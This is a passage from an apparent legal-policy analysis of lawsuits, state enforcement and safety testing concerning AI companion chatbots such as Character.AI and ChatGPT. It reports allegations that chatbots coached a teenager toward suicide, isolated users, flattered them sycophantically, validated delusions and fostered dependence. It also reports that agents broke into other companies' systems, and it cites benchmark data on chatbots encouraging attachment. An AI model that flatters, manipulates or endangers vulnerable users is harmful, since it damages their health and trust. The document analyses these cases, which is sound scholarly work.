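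A chatbot maker has difficulty meeting that condition. The user supplies a prompt, but the company trained the model and wrote its standing instructions, and the company's software composes a new reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that such AI-generated text would not qualify for protection. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said they don't think it covers generative AI.

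Companies can argue that a model only rearranges what users and websites have supplied. This argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page. Character.AI can also point out that users write the names and descriptions of many of its characters. Garcia alleged, however, that even these characters depended mainly on the company's own programming and training data. For example, another user may have described a character as a jealous queen, but the company's model generated the message asking a 14-year-old to stay faithful to her.

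Plaintiffs can also get around the immunity by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The claim concerned Snap's own product rather than anything the boys had posted. Plaintiffs can make the same argument about a missing age check or crisis alert.

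The two main defences also conflict, because the more a company insists that a chatbot's words are its own protected expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them. Goldman points out that by relying on listeners' rights, Character Technologies avoided saying who published the words.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia on 7 January 2026. The court then dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court papers did not disclose. Three of the other lawsuits, from September 2025, involved allegations of suicide, attempted suicide and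 sexual content, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

No court in these cases decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, whether Google shared the blame, or whether the chatbot's output is speech. Conway's ruling remains useful to other families, but it doesn't bind other judges.

The lawsuits may have led Character.AI to change its product. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which went further than any law then required. It was also under pressure from regulators, so the change can't be attributed to Garcia's case alone.

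On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11, a bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive on "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The bankruptcy cannot be attributed to lawsuits alone. The company also blamed high development costs and had debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

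A Chapter 11 filing normally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, though not against other defendants such as Google. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. A buyer on those terms acquires the chatbots but is normally not liable for past harm, so injured users have to claim a share of the sale price.

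Character.ai's bankruptcy auction ended at the start of December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won a licence and certain other assets for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million and the number of accounts at 21 million. The deal excludes under-18s' accounts. State regulators objected, and the bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

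The two bids total about $52 million, barely more than the company's reported minimum debts. According to Garcia, Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's model, in a deal that also brought the founders back to Google. Her effort to keep Google in the case therefore had a practical purpose, since a duty of care does little for an injured user if the only company that owes it has run out of money.

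### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also includes claims for unfair business practices and for Adam's death.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT coached their son towards suicide and isolated him from the people who loved him, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They blame ChatGPT's memory, imitation of empathy and constant validation. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). If true, this would greatly strengthen the negligence claim, because OpenAI already had the detection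 in place and needed only to act on it.

Besides damages, the Raines have asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse questions about methods of self-harm and warn users about psychological dependency (Godoy (2025), in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*). They are using an open-ended duty of care to ask a judge for a short list of prohibited harms.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Earlier illness alone doesn't defeat the claim under California's substantial-factor test, which Kaley met despite evidence of other causes.

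OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms of use forbade under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent, and forbade anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. This defence looks weak because manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and users often mention suicide to ChatGPT. Minors can also usually cancel their contracts, and Adam's parents can reply that they never accepted the terms.

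The 100 referrals are a problem for supporters of simple harm lists, because these conversations might have complied with a law that required only a referral to a crisis line. Under SB 243, the alleged coaching would be strong evidence that the operator's protocol had failed. Adam's Law, SB 1119, would probably have covered the alleged isolation and emotional reliance too. But it might not have required OpenAI to alert Adam's parents while he was alive, since a direct route to a crisis line can be enough.

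### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025. 

These seven lawsuits and *Raine* involve five deaths and three people who survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to manage all eight cases, and in February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request and added four newer cases. The combined proceeding is Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge rule on shared questions and evidence, though the cases can still have separate trials.

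The first eight cases concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and harm from April 2025 onwards. The claimants allege that OpenAI designed the model to foster dependency through persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. Four of the families add a claim of negligence per se, based on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That claim may be hard to prove, because the crime requires deliberate conduct, which a family would have to attribute to OpenAI rather than to the software.

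OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but the Raines opposed it, presumably because theirs was the furthest advanced. The order paused every case until a coordination judge took over. No trial date seems to have been set since. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Six of the first eight cases concern adults, whom most of the new harm lists protect far less than children. SB 243's suicide protocol covers adults, but a man whose chatbot keeps confirming his delusions may never mention suicide. The strict 2026 rules in New York and California would help him only if the operator had not established his age. A negligence claim does not depend on his age or on any mention of suicide, although he must still prove that the chatbot made his illness worse.

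In one of the added cases, the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case, reportedly because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was at fault. None of the state harm lists described earlier includes validating an adult's paranoia about a relative.

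In another case about violence, a woman alleges in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's argument is stronger in this case than in *Raine*, because to hold it liable, a court would have to extend the duty to strangers and treat another person's crime as foreseeable.

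### A claim built on conversations about philosophy

Mathias Habib's family filed a lawsuit in October 2026 after he died by suicide. According to the lawsuit, he was 15 and near the top of his class, and had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The lawyers expect the case to join Proceeding No. 5431.

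His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Neither word is dangerous, and a teacher might use both in one lesson. The family's claim depends on where the conversations as a whole led and how a boy his age was likely to take them.

A list of prohibited harms would probably have covered little of this. If ChatGPT told Mathias outright that death was freedom, the message might count as promoting self-harm, and New York's ban on "personal opinions" might also apply. But a chatbot could accurately and neutrally explain one pessimistic philosopher after another without breaking either rule. Time limits would also have done little, since his father describes "a few conversations" over three months. The complaint, as his lawyers summarise it, doesn't describe him as in love with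 a persona or unable to log off.

A duty of reasonable care lets a jury consider the conversations as a whole, but OpenAI still has serious defences. It can argue that nobody could foresee such a reaction in a healthy teenager, and that the same ideas are available in a library. The family can reply that a book doesn't adapt to how a particular boy responds to it. To prove carelessness, the family will need to identify something OpenAI should have done differently, such as checking whether a child's conversations were becoming more hopeless over successive sessions. This safeguard would require the company to store and analyse the private conversations of every teenager who asks about the meaning of life.

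## Enforcement by attorneys general and regulators

To win, the Habib family will have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused Mathias's death. A state attorney general can sue the company without a bereaved family as plaintiff, and often without proving that ChatGPT injured anyone in particular. Attorneys general usually rely on consumer protection law that predates chatbots. By late November 2026, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI or Character.AI, mostly on consumer protection claims.

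### Deceptive and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the states have similar laws of their own. The phrase is as open-ended as "reasonable care", but decades of cases have narrowed it. Under the test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies, a practice is deceptive if three things are true:

1. The company said something, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
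2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably. If the company was addressing parents or children, the question is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people chose to do.

A state can challenge a company's false claims about safety without proving that anyone was injured. Suppose a company advertises to parents that its chatbot refers every teenager in crisis to a helpline. Investigators open 100 accounts as fifteen-year-olds, type the same plea into each, and get no referral in 30 of them. The state can compare that result with the advertisement without arguing about what else might have harmed a child. The company would also struggle to argue that the standard is vague, because it set the standard itself.

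The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to a state's claim of misleading marketing than to a ban on flattery, because the state is challenging the company's advertising rather than the chatbot's replies, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Section 230 doesn't protect the company either, because the company wrote the marketing itself.

Deception claims are limited because they depend on what the company promised. A companion app's advertisement for "someone who is always there" may be true. A company can reduce its risk by promising less, which leaves parents worse informed and the product unchanged. Courts also tend to dismiss very general statements, such as a claim to care about safety, as sales talk that nobody relies on.

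Under the federal test, a practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This resembles the Hand formula, except that "likely to cause" lets the government act before anyone is hurt. But according to the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", which makes it harder to sue over dependence.

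Regulators may be able to get around this by focusing on financial harm. The invented farewell described earlier made users more dependent and also brought in $3 million in extra renewals. The FTC accepts that a small loss to many people can be a substantial injury, and it has penalized companies for manipulative designs that cost people money. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over buttons that led players into purchases they didn't want. A companion company would reply that its customers wanted to renew, and some of them certainly did.

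### The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

| Who sued | When (2026) | Defendant | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | January | Character.AI | Consumer protection, data privacy |
| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | OpenAI | Consumer protection; also a design code in Nebraska and privacy law in Montana |
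| Oregon | 17 November | OpenAI | Endangering children, misleading parents about safety |
| California | November | OpenAI | Deceptive safety claims, public nuisance |

Kentucky accused Character.AI of endangering children with a product it presented as harmless entertainment. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer, privacy and children's laws, and the later suits follow that pattern. The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

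The eight October suits are separate cases in separate state courts, but the states coordinated them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states use the same lawyers and that long passages of the suits are identical. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, which made the action look partisan. It looked less so in November, when Oregon and California, which both have Democratic attorneys general, filed their own suits.

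#### Which statements were deceptive

The main charge in October was that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix list what the states say created a false appearance of safety, including OpenAI's non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned; a pledge of computing power for safety research, which it didn't keep; and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

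These statements are not equally good evidence. A parent deciding whether to let a child install an app may well look at the age rating, so the rating is easy to call material. Far fewer parents will have chosen a chatbot because of its maker's corporate structure or research budget. Statements on those subjects may be more useful to the states as evidence of what OpenAI knew about the risks, along with the whistleblower warnings the complaints also cite.

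Florida's case rests more on advertising. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reproduces social media posts that reassured parents about teenagers' use of ChatGPT or promoted it for managing health care. It objects that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT displays a warning about mistakes, though a warning that people see only after signing up doesn't necessarily cure a misleading advertisement.

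Besides challenging OpenAI's promises, Iowa accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). This accusation resembles the failure-to-warn claims that families bring, but Iowa doesn't have to show that a particular parent would have acted on the warning.

#### Sycophancy and dependence

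The October complaints cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, prolong their use and make them dependent. Arizona makes the most specific allegations. It says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage long conversations, including with minors (Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*). It also says ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

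Florida focuses on ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, turned on by default and marketed as making ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat". The Florida Attorney General argues that the feature also reinforced whatever users confided, drew them into longer use and let the system simulate a personal connection. The deception claim is difficult because both descriptions could be true, so Florida has to argue that OpenAI misled people by mentioning only the benefit.

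Dependence is still a secondary argument in these cases. Most of the harms described in the October complaints are physical or can lead to physical harm, such as help with suicide or violence, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. The states use the AI's friendly manner to explain why users trusted the bad advice. A teenager who had only stopped seeing friends would add little to the case, for much the same reason that such a teenager usually can't sue for negligence.

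The complaints also cover matters other than relationships with chatbots, including tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tested its agents. A state could therefore win without any ruling on companionship. Nebraska's claim is the most relevant to chatbots used as companions. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act among the laws Nebraska invokes. That act requires tools for turning off features that prolong use, so a court may have to decide whether the requirement applies to a feature such as ChatGPT's memory.

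#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI points to its safeguards, including parental controls, break reminders and the teenage version of ChatGPT it introduced in August. It also told Levy (*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026) that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

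The average is good evidence that most teenagers aren't dependent on ChatGPT, but it provides very little information about those who might be. If 2 per cent of teenagers used it for five hours a day and everyone else for nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. OpenAI has the figures on its heaviest users, and the states can demand them.

The August launch matters more because, as Fortune notes, all the incidents in the October complaints may date from before it. Penalties can still cover past conduct, but a judge has less reason to order new safeguards if the company has already installed them. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens give them some support.

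#### What the states want

The states that sued OpenAI in October seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)). Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and disgorgement (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Disgorgement lets a state seek the profits from a harmful design without first persuading a court that OpenAI is a fiduciary.

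Florida also wants limits on the use of children's data and a ruling that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers (EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In late September the state asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI before any trial.

Per-violation penalties can add up to very large sums. Oregon is claiming $2.035 billion, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). The state's consumer law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, so the claim equals the maximum penalty for 81,400 violations. A court has to decide what counts as one violation, which could be each advertisement, each child who used the product or each misleading conversation. The total could differ a thousandfold depending on the answer.

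The public nuisance claims are less certain to succeed. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean water or a passable road. States used the theory against opioid manufacturers with mixed results. A successful claim would let a judge order a company to repair the damage. But companion chatbots affect people one at a time and in private, so it isn't obvious which shared right they interfere with.

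### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state for $18 billion, ending a trial over social media addiction among teenagers. The settlement was 3,000 times what the Los Angeles jury awarded Kaley. Levy reports that Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

An agreement like this turns a general duty into a list of specific measures. The states sued under broad bans on unfair and deceptive conduct, and Meta agreed to the measures to end the case. Afterwards, nobody has to decide whether a feature is unfair. If a judge has made the terms part of a court order, breaking them can be contempt of court.

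Negotiators also have an advantage over legislators because they have usually seen the company's internal documents and know which features matter. But they write the list in private, and each side has reasons to settle that are unrelated to whether a measure works. A state may want to announce a large sum, and a company may offer the changes that cost it least.

The list also binds only the company that signed it. Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI now says it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Both have a commercial motive. A company that has to make its product less engaging will lose users to competitors that don't, so it gains from a statute that binds everyone. Suits under an open-ended law can therefore lead companies to support a harm list.

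### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Penalties have little effect on a company that can't pay them. Character Technologies' bankruptcy doesn't automatically stop a case like Kentucky's, because the usual halt on lawsuits has an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Kentucky can still ask for an injunction and for a judgment setting the amount of the penalty. But it has to join the other creditors to collect the money, and in a liquidation, penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss rank behind ordinary debts.

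A group of attorneys general therefore told the bankruptcy judge that the company had to address privacy and the protection of minors before it could sell its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. The data may be the most sensitive thing a companion company owns, since it includes what people told characters they were in love with.

States can use bankruptcy law when a bankrupt company tries to sell personal data. If the company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer the data, it generally can't sell the data in breach of that policy until an independent ombudsman has been appointed and a judge has approved the sale. The genetic testing company 23andMe went through this process in 2025, and its ombudsman was Neil Richards, who had proposed the duty of loyalty with Hartzog. The protection is much weaker if the policy reserved the right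 to transfer all the data to a buyer.

Excluding minors' accounts from the sale solves only part of the problem. A 19-year-old woman may have confided in a character since she was 15, but her account could still be sold because it now counts as an adult's. An enforceable duty of loyalty that passed to the buyer along with the data would protect her better than a claim for damages against a company with no assets left.

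### Investigations by the FTC and the states

Families suing a company usually can't see its documents until a judge lets the case proceed, but attorneys general don't have to wait for that. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It demands records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors and elderly people, and sycophancy (Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). If OpenAI tested whether a warmer style kept people talking, the states may learn about it before any jury does.

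Warnings can also serve as evidence later. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The recipients included Replika, Nomi and Chai as well as the large technology companies (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). A company that received the letter and changed nothing will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable or the violation accidental.

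The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test for harm to children, approve characters, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The orders came under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, enough time for a chatbot to go through several generations of models.

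The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. State laws often allow penalties straight away, which partly explains why the states have moved faster. Concerns about free speech may also make the FTC cautious. In January 2025, it referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Department of Justice. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, objected that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment.

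### Italy and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a dedicated companion app before any American state did. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator was worried about children and emotionally fragile adults because the app was designed to influence its users' moods and had no effective age check.

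In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Its legal grounds were narrower than its original worries:

- Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data.
- Its privacy policy did not explain the processing properly.
- It had no means of checking ages, although it said that it excluded minors. The Garante found that the checks it added later were still inadequate.

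The Garante also ordered Luka to correct these failings and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model. Luka could challenge the fine in an Italian court.

The case was manageable because none of the three grounds required proof that Replika had made anyone dependent. For the same reason, it gives other companies little guidance about relationships. Luka could write a clear privacy policy, check ages reliably and still offer adults the same affectionate persona. The 2023 order was much less targeted, because stopping a companion app overnight cuts off users who are already attached to it as well as protecting people who might have become attached.

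### Enforcing the chatbot statutes

None of the eight states that sued in October 2026 had a companion chatbot law in force, so they had little choice but to use older, more general laws. But even a state with a harm list may prefer to use a general law.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to companion companies in November 2025 to tell them that the state's new requirements applied. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, so a company that broke the law every day for a year would owe about $5.5 million, or about 0.3 percent of the sum Oregon is claiming. A fine of that size would matter to a small companion app but not to OpenAI, which Florida says is worth more than $850 billion.

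California left enforcement of SB 243 to injured users. The best-known lawsuits can't test the law because they concern events before it took effect in January 2026. These include the suits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine and the seven filed in November 2025. The state's attorney general may be able to enforce it indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" business practices. That law lets public prosecutors sue over breaches of other statutes and ask for up to $2,500 per violation. Prosecutors wouldn't need to find an injured user, and a company without a suicide protocol could owe far more than the $1,000 that SB 243 offers each injured user.

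New York has also widened its general law. Until February 2026, its main consumer statute covered only deception. The attorney general can now also act against unfair and "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of someone's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. Legislators borrowed that wording from financial regulation, but it fits companion chatbots fairly well, and it protects lonely adults, whom the twelve categories for minors leave out. The attorney general would still have to show that the user could reasonably believe the company, through its chatbot, was acting in their interests.

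## How a breach and its effects are proved

Someone who sues over a companion chatbot usually has to prove what the chatbot did, that a reasonable company would have prevented it, and that this failure caused the harm. A regulator enforcing a harm list often needs to prove only what the chatbot did, because the legislature has already decided what the company should have prevented. The company holds most of the evidence. In an American lawsuit, outsiders get it mainly through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

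| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Who holds it | How others get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | What the chatbot and the user wrote, and when | The company, and often the user | The user's device or a data download; otherwise discovery or a subpoena |
| Model version, standing instructions, stored memories, safety flags | Why the chatbot replied as it did | The company | Discovery or a subpoena |
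| Product metrics and experiments | How a feature changed use and revenue | The company | Discovery or a subpoena |
| Internal messages | What staff knew, and which safeguards they rejected | The company | Discovery, a subpoena or a whistleblower |
| Risk assessments | Which dangers the company foresaw | The company, sometimes a regulator | A regulator's request, an audit or discovery |
| Test results | How often a safeguard fails | Whoever ran the test | Publication, or a new test |
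| Clinical history | When symptoms began, and what else might explain them | The user and their doctors | The user's consent; a company can usually demand it from someone who claims psychological injury |

### What the chatbot did

Chat logs record every word and when it was sent, so they are usually better evidence than anyone has of a conversation between two people. They don't show why the chatbot gave a particular reply, which may depend on an instruction or a stored memory that the user never saw. Typing the same words again won't establish the reason, because language models generate their words partly at random and the company may have replaced the model. If a company deliberately destroys logs it should have kept for a lawsuit, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the contents were unfavourable to the company.

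Logs sometimes contain the user's own description of dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in people's exchanges with AI companions, quotes a participant who was sad to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Such a message is good evidence of isolation, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot caused it.

A regulator checking for a listed output can run its own test instead of asking for logs. If the law requires a crisis referral and a tester sends *n* pleas for help without seeing a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 successful attempts, that limit is 1 per cent. If a million people a week mention suicide to a chatbot, a 1 per cent failure rate would still leave 10,000 of them without a referral.

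Patterns are much harder to test. AnthroBench, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for 14 human-like behaviours in chatbots, uses a simulated user who talks to the chatbot for five turns. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) reports that for nine of these behaviours, at least half the instances first appeared after the opening turn. A tester who sent only single messages would have missed those instances. But five turns are still very different from a year of evening conversations. A regulator could keep test accounts running for months, but the company might change the product in the meantime, and simulated users can't show whether real teenagers become lonely.

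Even a simple safeguard can depend on an account's history. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In the wider testing, alerts came only for accounts that had discussed such subjects for weeks. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation, but the test would have been more convincing without those accounts.

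### A test score as a legal threshold

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August and half afterwards. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, and chose 201. The testers then counted how often ChatGPT responded to those 201 in each of several ways:

| ChatGPT's response | Before launch | After launch |
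|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any resource (a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media expects a chatbot to recognise at least 95 per cent of the most serious cases, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms tested. A legislature could make it unlawful to offer teenagers a chatbot that gives a resource in fewer than 95 per cent of such cases. Companies would know what they had to achieve, and a regulator could check compliance in a few days.

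A score of 74 per cent is far below that threshold. With 201 prompts, chance could move the result by about six points either way, which can't explain the shortfall but could easily explain the fall from 77 to 74. Common Sense Media also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and that it didn't measure how closely its scorers agreed.

If the threshold for passing were 95 per cent, a chatbot whose true success rate was exactly that would fail the test about half the time, so the regulator would have to allow a margin. Companies could train their models to pass if the test prompts were public, but would know less about what the law required if the prompts were secret.

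A chatbot could also satisfy a rule that counted only missed referrals by referring everyone. The psychiatrists thought that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. Teenagers who see a hotline number whenever they mention trouble concentrating may have stopped reading such messages by the time they need one. A sensible threshold would limit needless referrals as well as missed ones, but it still wouldn't measure much of what makes a response good. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's responses to the crisis prompts included a question, often about the teenager's immediate safety, but afterwards only 13 per cent did.

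A threshold is much harder to defend for emotional attachment. CoMPASS, which Singh and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether a chatbot encourages a user who is becoming attached to it. An AI system plays one of four adults, such as a recently widowed man of 58, and talks to the chatbot for up to 12 turns. In some conversations, this simulated user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a replacement for other people. In others, it does none of these things. Two AI judges, one of them the same model that plays the user, score every reply on seven signals, from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging attachment. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026.

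The two judges ranked the eight models almost identically but used the scale very differently. One scored 52 per cent of replies as 0, while the other did so for only 9 per cent. If the law set a maximum average score of 1, all eight models would pass under the first judge, whose highest average for any model was 0.99. At least one would fail under the second, whose average across all the models was 1.26. The judges also disagreed in 10 of 24 planned comparisons about whether a particular kind of pressure had made a particular model worse.

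The ranking could still be useful in court. If one company's model avoids intimate language under the same pressure that leads another's to produce declarations of devotion, a safer design is probably feasible. Anthropic's two models scored lowest, and the use of an Anthropic model as both the simulated user and the main judge might have favoured them, but the second judge, an OpenAI model, produced nearly the same order. The ranking and scores do not show what happens to a real person after 12 turns, and none of the simulated users was a child.

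### What a reasonable company would have known and done

Companies often run experiments that outsiders can't. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes one from December 2025, in which the chatbot platform Agnes AI randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. Such an experiment shows that a less affectionate persona was practical. If the company also measured use, it knows how the warmer persona affected it.

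A company that never studies how its product affects users leaves less evidence against itself. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it joined researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a trial. But ignorance is only a partial defence, because negligence also covers what a company should have known.

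OpenAI has since published a good deal about what it knows. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, it listed safeguards in long conversations among the things it needed to strengthen. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often signs of trouble appeared:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
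|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The 0.15 per cent for suicide is a share of users, not of interactions as Fraser and colleagues describe it. Their estimate of more than a million conversations a week is therefore a count of people, some of whom may have several such conversations. The share of messages is smaller, presumably because people in distress also ask ChatGPT about other things. The two figures for suicide also measure slightly different things, since the one for users counts only explicit signs and the one for messages includes implicit ones. None of these rates shows how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of the people counted would have been suicidal or lonely without it.

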